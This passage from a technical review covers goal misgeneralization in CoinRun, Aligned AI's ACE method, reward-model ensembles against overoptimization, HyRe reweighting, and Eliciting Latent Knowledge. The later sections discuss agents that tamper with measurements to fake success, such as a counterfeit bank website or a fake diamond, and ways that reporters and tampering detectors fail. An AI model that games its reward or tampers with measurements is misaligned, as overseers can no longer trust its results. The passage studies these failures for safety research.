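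Armstrong often suggests that an AI could be conservative across its hypotheses, for example by maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Filan gave a case where this fails. One hypothesis is that he always wants a higher bank balance, and another is that he wants a higher balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a lower one after that. Beyond that length, the two hypotheses conflict completely, so no mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong accepted that conservative mixtures don't work for directly opposed values and called them a placeholder. But he would expect a real reversal to leave some trace in Filan's behavior, and he would ignore the possibility if there were no such trace.

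Filan then asked how a programmer would write that into an AI. Armstrong suggested scoring each hypothesis on several criteria, including simplicity, the absence of unexplained reversals, and agreement with *meta-preferences* (people's preferences about their own preferences). Most people, if asked, would say they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows.

Armstrong also expected strange hypotheses to cancel out in an average. Filan objected that if an AI values human happiness at +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under its reversal, the average is zero and the AI is indifferent. Armstrong answered that strange hypotheses lie on both sides of the established value. For each hypothesis that sets the value of human life at 0 instead of 1, there is another that sets it at 2, and the two average to 1. This answer works only if the AI already gives equal weight to departures in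 both directions. Filan made much the same point when he suggested that the method needs a prior over concepts. Armstrong would base that prior on complexity and on what human values are generally like, but he had not worked it out.

Filan's last doubt was whether lessons from simple image classifiers would carry over to a very powerful AI, which might need fixes that classifiers don't. Armstrong said he would never trust a method with such a system just because it worked on images. The image experiments were meant to help build a theory, which would have to be solid enough to justify using the method on a powerful AI.

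Armstrong also said that people often misunderstand his approach as relying on humans to choose between the extrapolations. He sees asking a person as a stopgap for today's systems and expects it to fail eventually. He thinks it is harder to make sure the candidates include the right extrapolation than to choose it. When Filan pointed out that someone would still have to filter out the crazy candidates, Armstrong agreed and said that his examples with only two candidates were simplified.

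### The CoinRun problem

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with an unlimited supply of computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

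In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They could have learned either to move right or to reach the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

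The agents were trained with PPO, which uses an *actor* to choose moves and a *critic* to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and they peaked when the agent was touching the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. This resembles an ensemble whose two members disagree and both fail to follow the intended rule.

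Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to skip it for the end of the level, and that more random levels helped further. In their work on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level later coped with coins anywhere in the level.

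Both remedies include some levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, and reward the agent for getting the coin in those levels. Designers who can do this may not need several hypotheses about the goal. But such exceptions are not always so effective. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then tried placing it at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

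### The Aligned AI experiment

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, studied the case in which designers can't provide rewards in the new levels. Their ACE agent learned in six steps:

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the far right, which provided examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example contained the last two images, because a single image doesn't show how the agent is moving, and a gray bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.
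2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. This gave at most 2,500 time steps, all without rewards.
3. The ACE algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded examples and produced two hypotheses about the reward. R₀ rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and R₁ rewarded getting the coin.
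4. A person saw one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the coin. This choice is a single bit of information.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 time steps in levels with random coins, using R₁'s scores as its reward.
6. The researchers tested it on 50,000 other levels with random coins.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the human choice and maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. Armstrong had described this behavior as the company's aim when it was founded. He wrote that an AI trained on videos of happy people would be safer if it considered that people might want actual happiness and then pursued both goals.

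A plain average is less cautious than the sum of logarithms he mentioned to Filan. In the earlier example, action A scored 1.0 under one goal and 0.3 under the other, while action B scored 0.6 under both. A had the higher average, but B has the higher sum of logarithms (−1.02, compared with −1.20 for A).

The researchers compared these agents with two others. The standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. The baseline was a program that randomly moved or jumped to the right and made no attempt to avoid monsters.

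| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| **Always goes right** | 55.50% | |
| **Standard agent** | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| **ACE, both goals** | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| **ACE, chosen goal** | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This compares the gains in the right-hand column, where 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. The ACE agent got 21% more coins than the standard agent, not four times as many, and it failed on 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent.

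Subtracting the baseline makes sense because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. But the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If always going right had succeeded in 50% of levels, the same two agents would have differed by a factor of 2.4, and if it had succeeded in 58%, by a factor of 12. The difference of 12.57 points between the two agents is a better summary because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

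These scores are also not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note that the two sets of scores are quite different. They report that one of the earlier researchers confirmed using a different baseline but considered the new scoring reasonable.

### Whether this solves the problem

The 2023 paper's title includes the phrase "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", and its abstract presents CoinRun as a challenge that ACE can solve. The improvement is too large to be explained by chance in which levels were tested, since with 50,000 levels the standard error is only about 0.2 points. However, each agent has just one score, and there is no measure of how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

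An agent that still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels may nevertheless have learned the right goal. It could be dying or getting stuck on the way to the coin, or it could be heading for the right-hand end of the level instead. Langosco and colleagues counted these two kinds of failure separately, but Armstrong and colleagues reported only the total.

They do describe two levels in which the agents' goals are easier to see. In one, the standard agent passes the coin and jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In the other, the standard agent stays on the left because monsters block the way, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which it can reach before the monsters get near. These levels are good evidence that the ACE agent sometimes seeks the coin, but two chosen examples can't show how often it does.

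An agent trained on the true reward in levels with random coins would show how much room for improvement remained. If that agent got the coin in 75% of levels, ACE would have closed about 79% of the gap between it and the standard agent. If it got the coin in 95%, ACE would have closed only 35%. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such an agent, but training one is practical. Trinh and colleagues did so in 2024 to provide an expert that a standard agent could ask for help. A program that learned when to switch between the two agents did better than the expert alone, so even the expert left room for improvement.

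The comparison also gave the ACE agents an advantage, since only they trained in levels with random coins. The 100,000 extra steps are 0.05% of the standard agent's training, and the levels differed from those it had trained on only in the coin's position, so general practice probably explains little of the gain. A fairer test would have given the standard agent the same number of extra steps with R₀ as its reward. The prudent agent partly substitutes for that test, because it seems to have had the same extra training. It scored 6.28 points less than the agent with the chosen goal, so the human choice appears to have made a difference.

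That choice also qualifies the abstract's statement that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment". The statement is accurate for the prudent agent, which reached 65.42%. The agent that reached 71.70% also had a person's answer about which situation deserved a reward, a small piece of information that the training data lacked.

The task was also favorable in other ways. The researchers knew there were two goals to distinguish, the 50 unlabeled levels came from the same generator as the test levels, and a person could tell the goals apart at a glance. The researchers had also foreseen which situations would separate the goals, which designers can't always do. And the goals didn't conflict the way the two bank balances do in Filan's example, since an agent could often get the coin on its way to the right.

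Publicity for the result overstated the evidence. In a press release, Aligned AI called itself the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, by teaching an AI to "think" in human-like concepts. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the previous best software got the coin only 59% of the time. That figure is the score of the company's own standard agent, and the experiment included no competing method for handling new conditions. Langosco and colleagues had already shown that a few rewarded exceptions greatly reduce the failure, so Aligned AI could claim to be first only among agents that get no rewards in the new levels.

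Kahn also wrote that ACE tests which of two objectives better accounts for the new data. But levels without rewards can't show which objective is right, and in the published experiment a person chose the objective. Armstrong and colleagues left automatic selection to later papers. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many unlabeled levels and eventually wanted the AI to find the right objective the first time it faced an unfamiliar situation.

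The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not how it produces the two hypotheses. Nobody outside the company could therefore check this central step at the time.

Armstrong and colleagues knew of no previous use of diversification in reinforcement learning. Their result suggests that a small set of unlabeled experience can be enough to separate two goals that the rewards never distinguished, and that an agent can then learn to act on the one a person chooses. The prudent agent outperformed the standard agent by 6.29 points, which suggests that generating the second hypothesis helps even if nobody chooses between them.

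Later results from Trinh and colleagues support the decision to form hypotheses from images instead of the standard agent's internal features. They trained two programs to decide when the standard agent should request help. The one given the images requested help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features requested help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Hypotheses based on those features might never have included the coin.

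### Later work

The ACE loss that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025 applies only to two-class classifiers, and they did not test it on agents that learn from rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and Gorman co-wrote the paper and Aligned AI partly funded the work, so it isn't an independent check on the CoinRun result. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as a class of algorithms, so the CoinRun experiment may have used a different version.

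Applying the published loss to CoinRun would take some care, because situations that separate the goals can be rare. If the agent touched a misplaced coin in one of every 50 saved time steps, the two hypotheses would disagree on about 2% of the data. Daniels and colleagues tested two bounds, and even the lower one, 10%, would require five times as much disagreement as there would be between the correct hypotheses.

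Other groups have reproduced the failure of the standard agent, but no one seems to have independently replicated ACE's success in CoinRun. In related work, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) examined what happens when new agents train on a reward function that a neural network learned from earlier data. Such networks can give very high scores to situations unlike any in the data, and the new agents may then seek out those situations. In one small simulated environment, combining five learned reward functions prevented this failure. The combined score tended to vary less on unfamiliar situations than a single network's score did, so the falsely high scores were lower. Because the method combined the reward functions instead of selecting the right one, it resembles the prudent agent more than the one with a chosen goal.

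Aligned AI raised $730,000 from early investors in 2023 at a $24 million valuation, and Gorman told Kahn that a patent on ACE was pending. In late 2025, Aligned AI (2025) was promoting "AI Chaperones", a system built on a large language model to detect and prevent one-sided emotional attachments to chatbots. It was also promoting a technology podcast hosted by Gorman.

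## Applying the method to reward models and oversight

In CoinRun, a person chose between two rewards by looking at two pictures. Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train or steer the language model. Those choices, like the CoinRun data, can fit more than one reward.

### Preference data that fit two rewards

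Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

where r is the score. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices more probable.

Suppose we rate helpfulness from 0 to 5 and measure length in hundreds of words. In one labeled pair, a person chose a 300-word response with a helpfulness of 3 over a 100-word response with a helpfulness of 1. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores length. Both score the chosen response 2 points higher, so both give the person's choice a probability of 88%. If the differences in helpfulness and length match like this in every labeled pair, the two models have the same loss on all the data.

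The two models' scores diverge when a system searches for high-scoring responses. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Either method can favor responses unlike those in the labeled pairs. The table shows both models' scores for three responses to a new prompt, along with three ways of combining the scores.

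| Response | Helpfulness | Length | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete, 150 words** | 4 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.97 |
| **Adequate, 300 words** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Rambling, 900 words** | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The helpfulness model picks the complete response, and the length model picks the rambling one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this kind of divergence in real reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked different ones first more than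 half the time. The models disagreed even more about the outputs of a language model trained with one of them as its reward model.

### Combining rewards instead of choosing one

Researchers have usually responded to this problem by combining the rewards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests the three rules in the table. *Overoptimization* means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

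In the table, the mean picks the rambling response because one model's inflated score outweighs the other's low one. The lowest score and the variance penalty both pick the adequate response, which neither model rates badly. Selecting the helpfulness model is the only method that picks the complete response. The two cautious rules can't pick it because the length model gives it a low score and the rules include no information about which model to ignore. A person could supply that information by comparing the complete response with the rambling one.

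Taking the lowest score also makes the result depend on an arbitrary offset in each model's scores. Adding 5 to all of the length model's scores for this prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on score differences. But the complete response then has the highest minimum score, while subtracting 5 would make it the rambling response. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each labeled pair close to zero. Selecting a single model doesn't require this correction, because an offset doesn't change how that model ranks the responses.

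Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to label the training pairs and later to measure the true quality of the responses. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models, built on the same pretrained model and differing only in their random seed. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

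With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty completely prevented overoptimization. Using the mean did not when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality.

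These results may be too favorable, because the judge also produced the labels. If it was biased toward long responses, the experiment would have counted that bias as part of the true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members came from five different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. They then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original language model's. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time with different pretraining runs, 87.3% with a shared run and 85.3% with a single reward model.

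Ensemble members that share a pretraining run start from the same features, and fine-tuning has only limited data to change them. An error that comes from those features can therefore appear in every member. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this in the responses that one reward model scored highest. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated these responses, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower.

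Even in the ensembles with different pretraining runs, the members shared errors. After RLHF, summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. About half of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so no way of combining their scores could have prevented them. If both models in our example scored responses by length, all three rules would pick the rambling response, and the variance would be zero.

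Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded each solution to a math problem with the average judgment of four language models from different families, including the model in training. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgment kept improving.

Averaging also fails when rewards are exact opposites, as in Filan's objection to Armstrong, so someone has to decide which reward to use. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem.

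### Reweighting many reward heads

HyRe, which appeared earlier among the selection methods, can make that decision from a few labeled pairs. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) first published it under the title *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. It works in four steps:

1. Attach 100 small heads to an existing reward model. Each head's score is the sum of a fixed random function and a function that training can change.
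2. Train all the heads on the same preference data by minimizing the sum of their ordinary losses.
3. Collect a few labeled pairs from the user or task of interest.
4. Weight each head in proportion to exp(−number of mistakes), which is the earlier formula with τ = 1, and score new responses with the weighted average of the heads.

In our example, suppose the helpfulness head ranks all five new pairs correctly and the length head gets three wrong. Their weights are then 95% and 5%, and the complete response scores 3.88, the adequate one 3 and the rambling one 1.38. Five labels are therefore enough to reverse the choice we got from the plain average.

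The random functions keep the heads from becoming identical. Where the training data determine the score, training makes each head cancel its own random function. Elsewhere part of the function remains, so the heads' scores differ. On a reward model with 2 billion parameters, the 100 heads add only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%.

Lee, Williams and colleagues trained heads for three existing reward models on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They tested the heads on RewardBench, a collection of 27 smaller datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. The last column shows the best single head, chosen using the test labels.

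| RewardBench accuracy | Original model | Equal weights | HyRe, 1 label | HyRe, 5 labels | HyRe, 10 labels | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GRM-Gemma-2B** | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| **GRM-Gemma2-2B** | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| **Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B** | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% |

With ten labels per dataset, HyRe improved on the original models by 1.0 to 2.7 points. It computes separate weights for each of the 27 datasets, so it needs 270 labels in total, and the user must know which dataset a new prompt belongs to. The gains were uneven. For GRM-Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.0% on safety but fell from 75.2% to 72.5% on the hardest chat comparisons.

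The heads varied widely in accuracy, even though they had all trained on the same preferences. Within each dataset, the best head was on average 73 percentage points more accurate than the worst. On one dataset about refusing offensive requests, one head ranked every pair correctly and another ranked every pair wrongly. HyRe still combined many heads, and after 20 labels its weights were about as spread out as those in an equal average of 43 heads.

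A test with two conflicting goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, shows the limits of reweighting. A reward model fine-tuned on comparisons about helpfulness reached 73.0% accuracy on them but only 32.6% on comparisons about harmlessness, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning for harmlessness had the opposite effect. HyRe raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%, far short of the 73.3% from fine-tuning, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.3% to 64.2%. (The published table seems to have the labels of its two HyRe rows reversed.) HyRe can only mix the heads it already has, and apparently few of them ranked responses well by harmlessness.

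### Training reward heads to disagree

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn worked on both DivDis and HyRe, but they didn't use a disagreement loss for HyRe's reward heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments such losses often produced worse ensembles, because the pressure to disagree could outweigh the training data and make the heads "diverse but inaccurate". They give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the method or its settings caused the problem.

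*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured how much worse individual models became when pairs of them were rewarded for making different predictions about text. At the lower of two settings, the difference between their predictions rose by 47.5%. That alone would have reduced the pair's combined loss by about 3.5 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, but the individual models became worse by 2.6 thousandths, which canceled almost three quarters of the gain. This is the tradeoff that Krogh and Vedelsby's formula describes. It matters less for someone who wants to select one model, provided that model is still accurate.

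Other recent reward ensembles get their variety from different sources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten linear heads, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, on one frozen language model to study how much reward models trained on the same data vary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a term to the loss that keeps its heads from collapsing to a single solution, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty when collecting new preferences.

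*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of reward models to represent disagreement between people. If 70% of people prefer one response, about 70% of the ensemble should prefer it too. Ensembles of two to four reward models often matched people's votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority. The members did rank responses differently, and the goal is to keep all of them rather than choose one, because different people can have different intended rules.

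The losses of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE could apply to reward models with little change, because choosing between two responses is a two-class problem. The unlabeled inputs would be pairs of responses from the language model being trained. Putting each pair in random order would balance the two classes, because every head would choose the first response about half the time. DivDis would then work best if helpfulness and length favored different responses in half of the pairs. Developers would have to keep adding new pairs, because training changes the responses the language model produces.

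### Ambiguity detection and multiple reporters

AI safety researchers were interested in detecting such ambiguity before DivDis. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, listed *inductive ambiguity identification* as an open problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted a learning system to recognize when its training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and to notify its operators.

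In the "Knows What It Knows" framework of Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". With a finite list of candidate rules and no noise, the learner can predict whenever all the rules consistent with the labels so far agree, and otherwise ask for the label. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with 100 candidates asks at most 99 questions. As with the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, the guarantee requires the correct rule to be on the list.

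The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a harder version of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show after each possible action. A second model, the *reporter*, reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

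Two reporters fit this training data. The *direct translator* reports what the AI's internal state represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, but if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The Center's researchers tested each proposed solution by looking for a conceivable case in which it would fail. For example, a preference for simple reporters fails if translating the AI's internal state is more complicated than simulating a person.

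A natural next step is to train several reporters that disagree on unlabeled cases. The same kind of test reveals several ways this can fail:

- The reporters might simulate different people, such as a novice and an expert. They would disagree about crude tricks, but both would be wrong about a trick good enough to fool the expert.
- One reporter might reverse the human simulator's answers whenever a case looks unlike the training data. It would be right about the hidden theft, but wrong about unfamiliar cases in which the diamond is safe.
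- Operators might allow an action only if every reporter answers that the diamond is safe. With enough different reporters, at least one might object to every action.
- The direct translator might be in the ensemble, but a person who judges the disputed cases from the camera footage would select the human simulator.

The first two are failures of coverage, similar to the irrelevant disagreements that image classifiers can learn. The last is a failure of selection that rarely arises when classifying cows and camels, because anyone can see which animal is in the picture.

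### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into a test for language models. Each example describes a series of actions and comes with several yes-or-no *measurements* of whether the desired outcome occurred. In the *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* set, some actions tamper with the measurements, and the developers don't know which ones. The task is to separate real successes from fakes, in which every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur.

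Daniels and colleagues tried DivDis and ACE on two of the four datasets in the benchmark:

- **Diamond in a Vault** consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber change a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the list's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake, the robber removes the diamond after the protector has overwritten the description and the shine, and a hard rock passes the remaining check.
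- **Generated Stories** consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyzes the transactions. In one fake, the AI builds a counterfeit bank website. GPT-4 also supplied the measurements and the "true" outcomes.

This is the tampered-sensor test from the discussion of unlabeled inputs. Its candidate rules are "every measurement is positive" and "the outcome occurred". The trusted set served as the labeled source data and the untrusted set as the unlabeled target data. The bound for ACE was 10%, about the share of fakes. Daniels and colleagues also used the fact that the two rules can disagree only when every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. They trained one head to answer "no" on the disputed examples, so they knew in advance which head should follow the intended rule and needed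 no labels to select it.

The experiments used small language models, CodeGen-350M for the programs and Pythia-1B for the stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. The measure is again AUC, here for ranking real successes above fakes. ACE and DivDis both beat two simple baselines on both datasets, and ACE beat DivDis, especially on the stories. The best method on both was *probing for evidence of tampering*, which scored 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it only on the programs.

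Probing uses information that ACE and DivDis did not have. It trains a small classifier to recognize untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, on the assumption that a contradiction signals failed tampering. ACE ignores all the untrusted measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. The benchmark's other two datasets could test this because they lack strong evidence of failed tampering, but the ACE experiments didn't include them.

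These results are encouraging but preliminary. Roger and colleagues had measured only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method, and Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. The tampering in the programs came from templates that people wrote by hand, not from an AI trained to tamper, and Roger and colleagues consider this dataset their least realistic. The untrusted examples were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so two heads could disagree because an example was difficult rather than because of tampering.

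### Whether a person can judge the disputed cases

Selection requires someone who can label disputed cases correctly. With reward models this is sometimes easy, since most people can tell a complete answer from a rambling one. But if the original data favored long answers because raters mistook length for quality, the same raters may repeat the mistake on the disputed pairs and select the model that rewards length. In their test of measurement tampering detection, Roger and colleagues assume that developers cannot obtain true labels for any of the untrusted examples, because these examples represent actions that people don't understand.

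This assumption may be too strict for many practical cases. An outcome can be expensive but still possible to check, and selection needs few labels. If opening the vault and examining the diamond cost $1,000, checking all 20,000 untrusted examples in the diamond dataset would cost $20 million, but checking 16 disputed ones would cost $16,000.

Operators can also treat every disagreement between heads as an alarm, so that they don't have to judge the disputed cases. In the diamond dataset, 40% of the untrusted training examples are real successes and 10% are fakes. Two heads that followed the candidate rules perfectly would raise an alarm for a fifth of the apparent successes, and every alarm would be correct. Heads trained in practice would also raise false alarms.

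Daniels and colleagues chose the head that answers "no" on disputed examples. This shortcut works only if tampering always makes an outcome look better than it is. In some of the stories from Roger and colleagues, another party tries to make a successful AI look like a failure. If that party succeeds, the correct answer is "yes". Such cases don't affect the published scores, which cover only examples with all measurements positive, but they could matter in practice.

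When some disputed cases are impossible to check, operators might select a head using the ones they can check and trust it on the rest. Labels from a careful inspector can rule out a head that predicts "the cameras show a diamond", but they fit "the diamond is in the vault" and "a careful inspector would find a diamond in the vault" equally well. Those two rules would disagree if the diamond were replaced with an imitation good enough to fool the inspector.
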